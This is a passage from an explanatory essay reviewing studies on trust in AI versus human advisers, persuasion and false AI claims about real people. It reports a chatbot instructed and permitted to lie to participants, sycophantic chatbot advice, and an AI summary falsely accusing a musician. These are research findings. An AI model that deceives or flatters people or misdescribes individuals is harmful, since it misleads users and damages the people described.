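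The companion video led people to credit the models with more mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things. They gave an average rating of 2.76 on a seven-point scale, against 2.40 for everyone else. Yet they trusted the models' outputs less than people who watched the tool video did, at 4.31 against 4.77.

Chen and colleagues then tested behaviour with 604 new participants in August 2025. Each participant answered eight hard factual questions with two possible answers, after reading a response from a fictitious AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's responses were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. For example, one said that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that diving there is banned.

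The videos, which described Theta as a companion or a machine, made almost no difference to how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The rate was between 74% and 77% in every group. Someone who ignored Theta and guessed would still have agreed with it half the time, so a rate of 75% would result if about half the participants followed Theta and the rest guessed. People therefore relied on Theta substantially, even though it was wrong half the time.

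All groups relied less on responses that contradicted themselves, but people who had watched the machine video relied on them least, agreeing 57% of the time compared with 62% for participants overall. The video may have made them more alert to inconsistencies. That alertness would offer limited protection against false claims about people, because a biography that merges two men can be consistent. Whether Theta was right had no reliable effect on agreement, though people agreed slightly more often when it was wrong.

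The questions were also trivia with nothing at stake, and no human offered a competing answer. Still, the null result is a reason to be cautious about studies that only ask people how much they trust an AI system, because the videos changed those ratings while people kept using the answers much as before.

### Conspiracy believers and a news chatbot

Trust in a machine may depend on what people think of the human alternatives. *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* (Dolan, 2026) describes Infobot, a chatbot built by University of Amsterdam researcher Shreya Dubey and colleagues. It offered eight headlines about climate change. Four represented mainstream science, and the other four opposed climate action or called climate change a hoax. Participants chose headlines, read the chatbot's summaries and then rated it.

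The first experiment had 177 participants in the United States, 84 of whom strongly believed in conspiracy theories in general. Those 84 trusted Infobot more than the 93 with low conspiracy beliefs did. But the two groups didn't differ significantly in whether they accepted human-caused global warming, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 58 people selected for their views on climate conspiracies. Those who believed in climate conspiracies also trusted the chatbot more than those who didn't.

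Dubey's team had suspected that people who think the mainstream media are biased would find a machine more neutral. The result fits that idea, but Infobot also gave the hoax stories equal space, which few newspapers would do, and conspiracy believers might have liked a human editor who did the same just as much. The experiment included no such editor, so it shows who liked the chatbot but not whether they liked it because it was a machine. Dubey warns that this kind of balance can make fringe views look as well supported as the scientific consensus.

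The nurse experiment is tentative evidence that distrust of humans matters. Dolan reports that people sceptical of conventional medicine rated the AI nurse and the human nurse equally competent, while less sceptical people rated the AI nurse much lower. Landrum calls this finding exploratory. If it holds up, an AI's claim about a person might be most persuasive to listeners who already doubt that person or similar people.

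### Whether people are responding to the content

Most of this may have little to do with machines. People may believe a chatbot's answer because its arguments are good, or look good, and would believe the same text from anyone.

The best evidence for this comes from conversations about conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued for or against it. The models moved average belief substantially in both directions. A model instructed to give only accurate information was far less effective at promoting conspiracies. Participants were always talking to an AI system, so the change in persuasiveness must have come from what it wrote.

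In experiments that keep the text constant and change the label, the AI label rarely helps. In the study by Landrum and colleagues, 1,502 adults rated the credibility of advice from a human nurse at 3.53 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.21 for ChatGPT and 3.13 for an AI nurse. Advice that matched common expectations scored 3.46, and medically accurate advice that went against them scored 3.12, so content and source mattered about equally. *The Disclosure Dilemma*, an experiment with 1,500 people, found that disclosing AI authorship at the start of a public health message made it less credible and reduced what readers retained by 17%. By contrast, students in Hovland and Weiss's study learned as much from sources they distrusted as from those they trusted.

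People can evidently rate AI text highly despite its label. *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*, from PsyPost, reports that both experts and lay participants tended to find AI-generated medical answers more thorough and accurate than doctors'. Yet participants trusted the accurate AI answers more when the researchers attributed them to a doctor.

Many readers may not register the source at all. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a German experiment in which an AI label on a nutrition text barely affected how people rated it. But only about 42% of those who were shown the label reported that the text had mentioned a source. The label could have had little effect because people don't mind AI authorship, or just because most of them missed it.

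Chaiken (1980) offers a way to reconcile these results by distinguishing between processing a message in detail and relying on simple rules, such as believing experts. Someone who argues with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory for ten minutes has plenty of content to assess, but someone who glances at a summary about a fiddler has little and may rely instead on a rule about machines or search engines.

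The content explanation also works differently for claims about people. Readers can partly assess an argument about climate change, but they can't tell from the text alone whether a stranger was convicted of a crime. They can notice how specific the text is, which puts the accused person at a disadvantage whatever people think of machines. A false accusation can include a date, a court and a sentence, while an honest denial is usually short because there was no event to describe. The labelling experiments remove this difference by giving every source the same words, so they could underestimate how well an AI system's account would do against a real denial.

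A machine's disagreement may also damage a person's credibility directly. A Penn State-led team gave 135 adults a short online therapy session with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor, who then consulted an AI system for a second opinion. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) reports that participants found the doctor's assessment more credible when the AI system agreed. When it disagreed, they saw more medical uncertainty and thought the doctor lazier. Dr. Alex was giving a professional opinion and knew only what participants said about their lives in the session. But someone who contradicts an AI summary about themselves could suffer a similar loss of credibility, because listeners may start to wonder what is wrong with the person even if they don't find the summary more believable.

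## Algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion

Credibility ratings don't show how far people change their minds. Researchers who study advice measure that directly. A participant makes an estimate, sees some advice and then estimates again. The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the participant moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

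Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 100 sweets, reads advice of 160 and settles on 130. They have moved 30 of the 60 between their first guess and the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. The measure becomes erratic when the advice is close to the first guess. Someone who starts at 158, reads 160 and ends at 161 gets a weight of 1.5 after moving by only 3.

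The best weight depends on who knows more. If both parties' errors are independent and neither tends to guess high or low, it is:

best weight = (own typical error)² / [(own typical error)² + (adviser's typical error)²]

If two people guess equally well, the listener should move 50% of the way toward the adviser's estimate. If the listener typically misses by 20 pounds and the adviser by 2, the listener should move 20²/(20² + 2²), or 99%, of the way. People usually move too little. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) report in *Algorithm appreciation* that people usually move 30–35% of the way, when 50% would be more accurate for advice from a randomly chosen peer.

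Although a conviction isn't a quantity, the probability a listener assigns to it is. In the earlier festival example, an AI report raised that probability from 0.5% to 31%. If the report counts as advice of 100%, its weight was about 0.31. That weight was correct given the example's invented error rates, so giving advice a low weight can be good judgement.

Researchers have found that people sometimes give advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm rather than a person, which is called algorithm appreciation, and sometimes give it less, which is called algorithm aversion.

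### People who had seen an algorithm make mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to play the role of a business school admissions officer. Participants used details such as test scores and work experience to predict how past students had ranked in their class. A statistical model made predictions from the same information.

Some participants first made 15 practice forecasts and learned the right answers. A second group saw the model's forecasts with the answers, a third did both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

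Among people who saw both sets of practice forecasts, the model's predictions missed by 23 percentile points on average and their own missed by 27. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. Average confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale among those who did no practice forecasts and 2.49 among those who saw only the model's results. Seeing their own mistakes didn't significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on themselves.

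Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when people ranked American states by airline passengers, a task on which human errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. The pattern also appeared when people chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's, so loyalty to their own judgement was not the only cause. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, and most comparisons showed aversion even among them.

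One reason may be that people expected too much of the model. In the largest study, participants with no practice thought it would get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. Participants also thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes, so they may have seen a model's mistake as a permanent defect but expected a person to correct theirs.

Readers of an AI summary about a stranger rarely find out whether it was right. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors they don't see. The person it describes, however, can recognise a false claim immediately. MacIsaac had good reason to lose trust in AI Overviews, but the leaders at Sipekne'katik had none until they learned of the error, after they had cancelled the concert.

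People don't always reject an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts slightly. Being able to ask a chatbot for a different answer might have a similar effect. But this would falsely reassure users if the chatbot had mistaken one man for another, since rewording the answer wouldn't correct the mistake.

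### People who had seen no mistakes

Logg and colleagues studied people who knew nothing about an adviser's record. In their first experiment, participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph. They then saw an estimate of 163 pounds as advice, one pound below his true weight. The estimate was the average of 415 earlier guesses, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it either to people or to an algorithm that had combined their guesses.

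In the second experiment, participants forecast the positions of ten songs on the Billboard Hot 100. In the third, they read a description of a woman called Julia or a man called Mike and predicted how that person would react to a potential date, such as how attractive and funny Julia would find a man in a photograph. Again, everyone saw the same numbers under different labels.

| Task | Participants | Weight of advice, human label | Weight of advice, algorithm label |
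|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Song rankings | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| The same man's weight, with one human adviser | 102 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Participants gave more weight to advice labeled as coming from an algorithm every time. In a version where 52 further participants chose their adviser, 39 picked the algorithm over another participant. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the romantic attraction results, and on average the researchers wrongly expected people to give the human advice more weight.

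However, the human advisers were other participants with no special knowledge, so a preference for the algorithm could reflect a low opinion of strangers' guesses. The advisers also couldn't ask Julia whom she liked, because she existed only as a description. If she were real, the obvious comparison would be between the algorithm's prediction and her own account.

The term "appreciation" can also overstate how much people deferred to algorithms. In another estimation task, with 671 participants, Logg and colleagues explained that the algorithm's advice drew on 314 people's estimates, while the human advice came from one of those people. Participants gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34 and the individual's 0.24. The researchers calculate that the most accurate weights would have been 1 and 0.5, so participants relied on the algorithm far too little even though they preferred it.

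### People's own judgement and professional experience

Algorithm appreciation weakened when people could rely on their own judgment instead. Logg and colleagues used the airline task from the 2015 research but showed participants no results beforehand. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% of people staked their bonus on the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own estimate. People were about equally confident in the algorithm in both cases, but they were more confident in themselves than in another participant.

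The researchers also compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 members of the public. Both groups estimated the weight of the man in the photograph and made three forecasts, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The public gave more weight to algorithmic advice than to human advice. The professionals gave little weight to either, so they were reluctant to take advice in general rather than averse to algorithms in particular. Their forecasts were about as accurate as the public's after human advice, but less accurate after algorithmic advice, because they made less use of it than the public did.

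Like these professionals, a firsthand witness may be hard to persuade, but with better reason. The professionals were forecasting events that nobody had yet seen, whereas a man knows whether he has been convicted. A listener may find it hard to tell justified certainty from overconfidence.

### How the two findings fit together

The findings on algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion conflict less than they appear to. As Logg and colleagues point out, participants in the 2015 research who hadn't seen the model's results either preferred it or were indifferent. People seem to begin with a fairly good opinion of algorithms and lower it when they see them make mistakes. The two groups of researchers mostly measured that opinion at different points in the process.

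Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, analysed 163 studies that compared preferences for AI and for humans. They argue that people prefer AI when it seems more capable than humans at the task and the task doesn't seem to need personalisation (attention to someone's individual circumstances), and that otherwise people prefer a human.

MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no — even when AI is right* (2025) reports that coders rated each study on how capable AI would seem in that setting and how much personalisation the task would need. People tended to prefer AI for forecasting a product's sales or dating a painting, where it seemed capable and little personalisation was needed. Medicine often needs more. For example, some patients want a human doctor to check for skin cancer even when an AI system is more accurate, because they feel that their case is unique.

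Under this theory, the patient wants personal attention because the decision is about them. A festival organiser looking up a fiddler's record isn't asking for attention to their own circumstances, and the machine heuristic may make AI seem more capable. Both conditions for preferring AI would then hold for the organiser, even if the AI has misdescribed the fiddler and he badly needs someone to consider his individual case. The romantic attraction experiment fits this reading. Taste in partners is very personal, but participants were predicting someone else's taste, and they favoured the algorithm.

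That is an extrapolation, because the studies compared AI with human decision-makers or advisers, not with the person concerned. The coders' ratings may also differ from what participants thought. MIT Sloan reports that AI did better in studies of attitudes than in studies of behaviour.

Average preferences don't reliably predict what people will prefer in a particular case. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 participants and found that consumers had a small average aversion to AI, of 0.21 standard deviations. But responses varied with the setting and with what researchers called the AI, and they varied enough that a new experiment could find a clear preference either way. Zehnle and colleagues propose that aversion is often an artefact of how researchers study it. *In Praise of Computation* (Sunstein and Reisch, 2025) reports that people divided about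 equally when offered a simple choice between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings. After learning something about the algorithm, many switched to it, but many others didn't.

### Recommendations about experiences

People may also distinguish between facts about a thing and what it is like to experience it. In *Artificial Intelligence in Utilitarian vs. Hedonic Contexts*, Longoni and Cian (2022) describe a "word-of-machine" effect, in which people favour an AI recommendation when practical qualities matter most and resist it when pleasure or sensory experience does. By this account, a shopper might trust an AI system to find a warm coat but ask a friend which one feels nice to wear.

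The explanation is that people think AI systems judge practical qualities better than humans do and enjoyable ones worse. Darden's *Word of machine effect* notes that this belief needn't match how competent the systems are. The preference for AI on practical matters reversed when the recommendation had to suit someone's unique preferences, which agrees with the findings on personalisation. The effect disappeared when AI assisted a human recommender instead of replacing them, and the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Trust AI Recommendations or Resist Them* (2020) reports that the pair did as well as a human alone.

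This research comes closer to firsthand testimony than estimates of a stranger's weight do, because a friend who recommends a dessert may have eaten it. It suggests that people would rather hear about an experience from someone who can have it, a preference that should favor MacIsaac's report of fear on stage. But a recommendation is a prediction about what the listener will enjoy, while a report of fear concerns only the speaker. A friend can be right about having enjoyed a dessert and still recommend it to someone who hates it.

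### A human expert, a company AI and a personal AI

In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people played city managers in an online game as part of a university course. They forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme, saw advice and then revised their forecasts. The game presented the advice as coming from an organisation's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert, but the researchers had written all the numbers in advance.

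Which adviser had the most influence depends on how one averages the results:

| Adviser, shown alone | Weight from pooling all rounds | Average weight of advice per person |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation's AI | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The pooled method gives more influence to rounds where the advice was far from the first forecast. Suppose one person is 10 units from the advice and moves 2 toward it, while another is 100 units away and moves 70. Their individual weights are 0.2 and 0.7, which average 0.45. The pooled method counts each weight in proportion to the square of the distance and gives about 0.70. On the per-person measure, the differences between advisers could easily be due to chance. The advisers also appeared on different tasks in a fixed order, so even a clear difference might have come from the tasks.

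When both AI systems gave advice, participants' final forecasts weighted the organisation's AI at 0.37, the personal AI at 0.28 and their own first forecast at 0.35. The game never paired the human expert with an AI system, so no participant had to choose between conflicting advice from a person and an AI.

Liu and Sinchaisri also made the personal AI harder to reach by requiring participants in some rounds to type a code within a time limit to see its advice. With four characters and ten seconds, participants obtained the advice in 51% of rounds. With ten characters and eight seconds, the share fell to 20%, partly because many attempts failed. Twenty of the 69 participants never obtained the advice in these rounds.

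Here it took effort to consult the AI system. When an organiser is checking on a musician, it usually takes more effort to consult the musician, because the organiser has to find them and ask an embarrassing question, while the AI summary appears without anyone requesting it. If a short code is enough to put people off, the trouble of contacting someone could explain many cases where nobody asks for that person's account.

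Much of the paper concerns how an adviser should respond when the listener may also consult a personal AI. Mathematically, the adviser should overshoot. If the truth is 160 and the personal AI's estimate will be 130, an adviser who answers 190 brings the average of the two back to 160. In the game, this reduced participants' average error from 30.3 to 24.9, though the difference was too uncertain to rule out no benefit. A falsely accused man can't use this strategy honestly, because he can't go further than saying that he has no convictions.

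### When the label makes little difference

Some evidence suggests that people treat human and AI advice similarly. In 2022, Kailas Vodrahalli and colleagues published data from four tasks in which members of the public stated how strongly they believed something before and after seeing advice. The advice was the same whether it was labelled as coming from a human or an AI. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) reanalysed the data in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* and found similar changes in belief under both labels. They call this evidence suggestive, and people could still modestly prefer one source in particular tasks even if the average patterns are similar.

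Their own experiment used only AI advice, but it shows how people respond when that advice conflicts with their own judgment. In each of 160 rounds, 377 Americans looked at a photograph of a face and gave the probability that the person was over 21. An "AI Assistant" then told them which side of 21 was more likely, and they could revise their answer. The assistant was right 76% of the time. Participants' first answers were on the correct side 61% of the time, yet they left those answers unchanged in 79% of cases.

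When they did respond, they moved furthest if the assistant contradicted a confident belief. One simple rule fitted the average results well. If the assistant agreed with them, participants kept their first belief. If it disagreed, they moved part of the way towards 50%:

new belief = 0.44 × first belief + 0.56 × 50%

A participant who saw only a 1% chance that a person was over 21 would move to about 28% if the assistant chose "over 21". The assistant chose "over 21" for 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who weren't, a likelihood ratio of 2.75. By Bayes' rule, that should raise a 1% belief to only about 3%, assuming that the assistant's errors were independent of the participant's. Some of the gap may exist because people who entered 1% weren't that sure. Kovach and colleagues also found that individuals varied a good deal, and that telling participants how accurate the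 assistant was barely changed how they responded.

If people react to accusations in the same way, festival organizers who see a 0.5% chance that a musician is guilty would raise it to about 28% after reading an AI report accusing him, however reliable the report was. In the earlier example, 28% would be roughly right for an average musician but far too high for one who shares a surname and region with an offender. Guessing strangers' ages is a low-stakes task, though, and organizers might think harder before deciding that someone is a criminal.

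### Opinions and firsthand knowledge

Kovach and colleagues point out a problem with any experiment that changes only the label on the advice. To keep the advice the same, researchers must either mislead people about its source or choose human advisers who happen to agree with the AI, and those advisers aren't typical humans. The problem is greater with a witness, because a witness is useful for knowing something the other sources don't, and identical advice removes that advantage.

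An adviser could also answer the questions in these experiments using the same kind of information as the participant. An algorithm can estimate a man's weight from the same photograph participants see, but it usually has no access to what a witness saw.

The photograph task would be closer to a dispute over firsthand testimony if the man in the photograph could state his own weight. Suppose a participant's guesses typically miss by 20 pounds and the algorithm's by 10, while the man weighed himself that morning and is accurate to within about 2. With three independent sources, the earlier formula gives a best final estimate that is based about 95% on the man's report, 4% on the algorithm's estimate and 1% on the participant's own guess. Favouring the algorithm would be a serious mistake here, although it was harmless when the alternative was a stranger's guess. If the man hadn't stepped on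 a scale for years and also typically missed by 10 pounds, his report and the algorithm's estimate should count equally.

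## Chatbots and human advisers compared in conversation

In most of the advice experiments so far, the adviser gave a number or a short verdict, and participants couldn't ask for reasons. A chatbot can answer questions and objections, as a person can, and researchers have recently compared the two in live text conversations. None of the human advisers in these studies had witnessed anything, but the studies are closer than the earlier experiments to how people use chatbots. One also tests whether people stop believing a chatbot that is wrong every time.

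### A chatbot that was always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments using 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone takes a rock out of a canoe floating in the pool and puts it in the water. (The level goes down.) Such questions are harder than they look, and students in a trial run got only 47% of them right, slightly worse than guessing.

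Participants answered all 30 questions and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told it to argue for an assigned answer and allowed it to lie. Participants read that the adviser "may not always be correct".

In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. It agreed with the participant's original answer in two of the four, so participants couldn't judge it just by how often it disagreed. In the fifth conversation, it disagreed with every participant, and the researchers counted how often participants switched to its answer.

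The 123 students in Experiment 1 learned the correct answer after each conversation, while the 128 in Experiment 2 got no feedback. In both experiments, the fifth question was one the student had been unsure about. Experiment 3 assigned feedback at random, and its fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The chatbot therefore had to talk students out of a true belief. Of the 420 students in this experiment, 203 talked with the chatbot.

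| Fifth question | Feedback | Switched, chatbot always right before | Switched, right half the time | Switched, always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure (Experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Student unsure (Experiment 2) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Student confident and right (Experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Student confident and right (Experiment 3) | No | 38% | – | 48% |

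Students who received feedback relied less on a chatbot that had been wrong. Without feedback, the chatbot's record had no detectable effect on how much students relied on it, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. The 48% is striking because students this confident would have switched by chance less than 3% of the time.

After learning that a chatbot had been wrong four times out of four, 61% of unsure students still followed it. Whether this was reasonable depends on how much they trusted it beforehand. If a student thinks her own answer has a 60% chance of being right, about the average here, and starts as though she had seen the chatbot give one right answer and one wrong one, four more mistakes make its record one right answer out of six. Its answer then has a likelihood ratio of 1/5, and she should give it only about a 12% chance of being right. If she starts as though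 she had seen nine right answers and one wrong one, the same mistakes make its record nine out of fourteen. The likelihood ratio is then 9/5 and the chance is about 55%, so switching is reasonable.

The students seem to have trusted the chatbot a lot at first. Their reliance on it was high in the first conversation and fell only when they learned of mistakes. Jones and colleagues had expected people to distrust the chatbot until it proved itself, but the result agrees with the earlier finding that people think fairly well of algorithms until they see one make a mistake.

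Students without feedback noticed some bad arguments. In Experiment 3, when the chatbot disagreed with them in the first four conversations, they adopted its answer 81% of the time if it was true and 48% of the time if it was false. Yet those who had resisted false answers were no more sceptical in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

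Even this resistance depended on people already having a confident opinion. Across the experiments, the researchers estimate that true answers were only about one percentage point more persuasive than false ones for people who were 50% confident, but about 17 points more for people who were 90% confident. Someone reading about a stranger's criminal record usually has no confident opinion. A promoter in another province would have had little reason to find the claim about MacIsaac implausible, though his neighbours might have.

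In Experiment 3, some students received a single message instead of having a conversation. The message named an answer but gave no reasons. In the fifth round, 17% switched after reading the message, compared with 42% after a conversation. Students knew that an AI assistant had supplied the message, so respect for machines can't explain why the conversations were more persuasive. The chatbot's explanations, or the experience of talking to it, must have made the difference. A witness who says only "that never happened" may be at a similar disadvantage, although listeners can believe a witness because the witness was there, a reason that doesn't apply to an unexplained answer about physics.

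### People in place of the chatbot

Experiment 4 compared GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, with human advisers. The researchers recruited American adults online and kept data from 386 participants: 263 who made decisions and 123 who gave advice. Of the decision-makers, 140 talked to GPT-5 and 123 to another participant. All the decision-makers received feedback. The adviser was right in either all or half of the first four conversations.

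Decision-makers chose GPT-5's assigned answer in 83% of conversations and a human adviser's in 65%, including conversations in which the adviser agreed with them from the start. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, GPT-5 persuaded them 83% of the time and humans 50%.

People may not have been responding to the adviser being a machine, although Jones and colleagues describe the result as greater trust in chatbots. The researchers called both kinds of adviser "an advisor". Among people who had talked to GPT-5, 94% identified it as an AI system, but so did 53% of those who had talked to a person. Whether they thought the human adviser was an AI system made little difference to how often that adviser persuaded them (51% versus 47%).

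GPT-5's messages were also much longer than the human advisers', with a median length of 237 characters compared with 56. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that such a difference can matter a great deal. In their experiments on British policy questions, AI systems changed people's views more than elite competitive debaters did. The AI had a 4.1 percentage point advantage even over debaters who had practised against it, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write messages of about 50 words at human speed.

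The human advisers also generally knew less than GPT-5, and many understood the subject poorly. The researchers assigned each one an answer to defend regardless of what the adviser believed, and 48% of the time it was the opposite of the one the adviser had given earlier. Even when defending a true answer, human advisers made a false statement in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One human adviser claimed that Mount Everest "isn't even a mile tall". People who preferred GPT-5's explanations may have done so because those explanations were better.

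In Experiment 4, people had no reason to favour the human adviser as an eyewitness. A closer test of firsthand testimony would use an adviser who had dropped a rock from a canoe into a pool and watched the water. People could then weigh that adviser's report of what happened against GPT-5's explanation.

The results offer some evidence that talking to a person helps a listener detect falsehood. In the fifth conversation, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones. GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time, a gap that could be due to chance. The human gap came mainly from advisers defending an answer they had originally rejected, who succeeded 74% of the time if it was true and 26% if it was false. Advisers defending their own original answer succeeded 56% and 43% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant.

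If that pattern holds elsewhere, questioning a witness may expose a lie more easily than an honest mistake. A pedestrian who misremembers the colour of a traffic light could be nearly as convincing as one who remembers it correctly. But the sample was small, and these advisers had to improvise false arguments about physics, whereas a man who falsely denies a conviction has a simpler story to tell and more time to prepare it.

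In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot was more persuasive than people who earned more when quiz takers chose the answer they were promoting. The study had 1,242 participants, and quiz takers earned more for correct answers. They knew that their partner might be a human or an AI system, but not which. They chose the promoted answer 67.5% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, and 59.9% with a human. When the promoted answer was wrong, they chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with a human. Claude also wrote about five times as many words per chat, which might explain some of its advantage.

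Liu and colleagues found more learning than Jones and colleagues did. Claude's advantage began at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about one point with each question. Quiz takers followed Claude 60.5% of the time after they had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Perhaps payment made them more careful, or perhaps those who resisted once were harder to persuade. The second explanation is less likely to account for the whole difference, because people who had resisted a human persuader in the same way followed that persuader about as often afterwards.

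### Higher ratings, similar donations

Quiz questions have a correct answer that a good adviser can explain, unlike decisions about one's own money. In the money decisions studied here, a large advantage in rated trustworthiness made no clear difference to what people did.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied 572 people, about 150 of whom served as advisers. The others entered a real lottery for £97 and decided how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The researchers told participants truthfully which kind of adviser they had and did not instruct either kind to push for a larger or smaller donation.

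People rated the chatbot's trustworthiness at 5.64 out of 7 on average and the human adviser's at 4.35. The difference is 0.92 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual ratings vary), which is large for this kind of study. People also rated the chatbot as more rational and its advice as more convincing. Yet they gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, compared with £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. These differences in giving were not statistically significant. A modest effect is still possible, since the data are consistent with people giving anywhere from about £8 less to about £3 more after talking to the chatbot than after talking to a human.

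One explanation is that the two kinds of adviser recommended similar amounts. When they named a sum, the chatbot suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90. Suppose someone plans to give £30 and hears a suggestion of £36. If she moves 30% of the way toward it, she gives £31.80. If she trusts the adviser enough to move 60% of the way, she gives £33.60, so doubling the weight of the advice adds only £1.80 to her donation.

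Trust can matter much more when the claim is an accusation. In the festival example, the listener starts with a 0.5% belief that the musician is guilty. Doubling the weight of the AI report from 30% to 60% would raise the listener's final belief from about 30% to about 60%. Maier and colleagues' result therefore gives little reassurance about cases where an AI system and a person contradict each other.

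The suggestions could have been less similar. When the researchers asked the same model on its own how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 trials, but in conversation its suggestions moved towards what users wanted. The researchers judged that it affirmed users' plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and that neither openly challenged the plans more than 3% of the time. An adviser that approves of someone's plan may earn a good rating without changing it.

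But sycophancy probably explains only part of the ratings. People who thought the chatbot agreed with them more also trusted it more, but the correlation was weak (0.22, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The chatbot also wrote more than the human advisers, averaging 525 words per conversation against their 64.5, and more often shared facts about the charity and gave reasons for its suggestions. The trustworthiness scale measured whether participants thought the adviser was honest and competent, consistently gave its best answer, and was loyal to them. A stranger who typed a few short replies could score badly on that scale without having said anything false.

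Only 64% of people with a human adviser believed the adviser was human, despite the researchers' assurance. The ratings and donations followed the same pattern when Maier and colleagues looked only at those who believed it, so disbelief doesn't seem to explain the result.

Maier and colleagues' study also doesn't rule out that chatbots can change how much people give. In one of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI systems were over three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. Those systems were used to persuade, whereas Maier and colleagues asked for advice on a decision, and the advice mostly fitted what people already intended.

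Conversely, people may follow a chatbot they rate as unreliable. Students in Jones and colleagues' first experiment gave the always-wrong chatbot only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% followed it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) explains that automation researchers distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a choice. People may rely on a source they distrust when they are unsure and have nothing better, or ignore one they trust when they are confident in their own judgement.

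Convenience also affects which source people use. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied more on the AI systems, partly because of social barriers to approaching the experts. A survey might likewise find that festival organisers trust a musician's account of his own record more than an AI summary of it, even if they never ask him because asking feels awkward.

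### Choosing an adviser for facts, feelings and money

Whether people would consult an AI system or a human may depend on what they want to know. In *A race to belief*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) gave 102 psychology and nursing students in Colombia 30 short scenarios, some calling for factual guidance and others for advice on a social or personal matter. For each scenario, the students moved a slider between an AI system, such as ChatGPT, and a human. They tended to choose the AI system for factual questions and the human for social ones.

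The researchers analysed the choices with a drift diffusion model, which treats a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence. The model represents this build-up as a point that starts between two lines, one for "AI" and one for "human", and wanders until it reaches one of them. The drift rate is the point's average speed and direction. If people favoured AI before reading the scenario, the point would start closer to the "AI" line. If the scenario itself made AI seem preferable, the point would start near the middle and drift towards that line.

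The estimated starting point was 0.52, where 0.5 is halfway, so the students seem to have had no general preference for either source before considering the question. The average drift rate was −1.26 (towards AI) for factual scenarios and 0.70 (towards the human) for social ones. The researchers report a strong correlation between drift rates and slider positions, but this is weak evidence for the model because they used the slider choices to estimate the drift rates.

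The AI system always appeared on the left and the human on the right. This can't explain why preferences reversed between factual and social scenarios, since the positions stayed the same. But if students tended to move the slider left, that would have strengthened the apparent preference for AI on factual questions and weakened the apparent preference for humans on social ones. The two drift rates therefore can't show that the preference for AI was stronger than the preference for humans.

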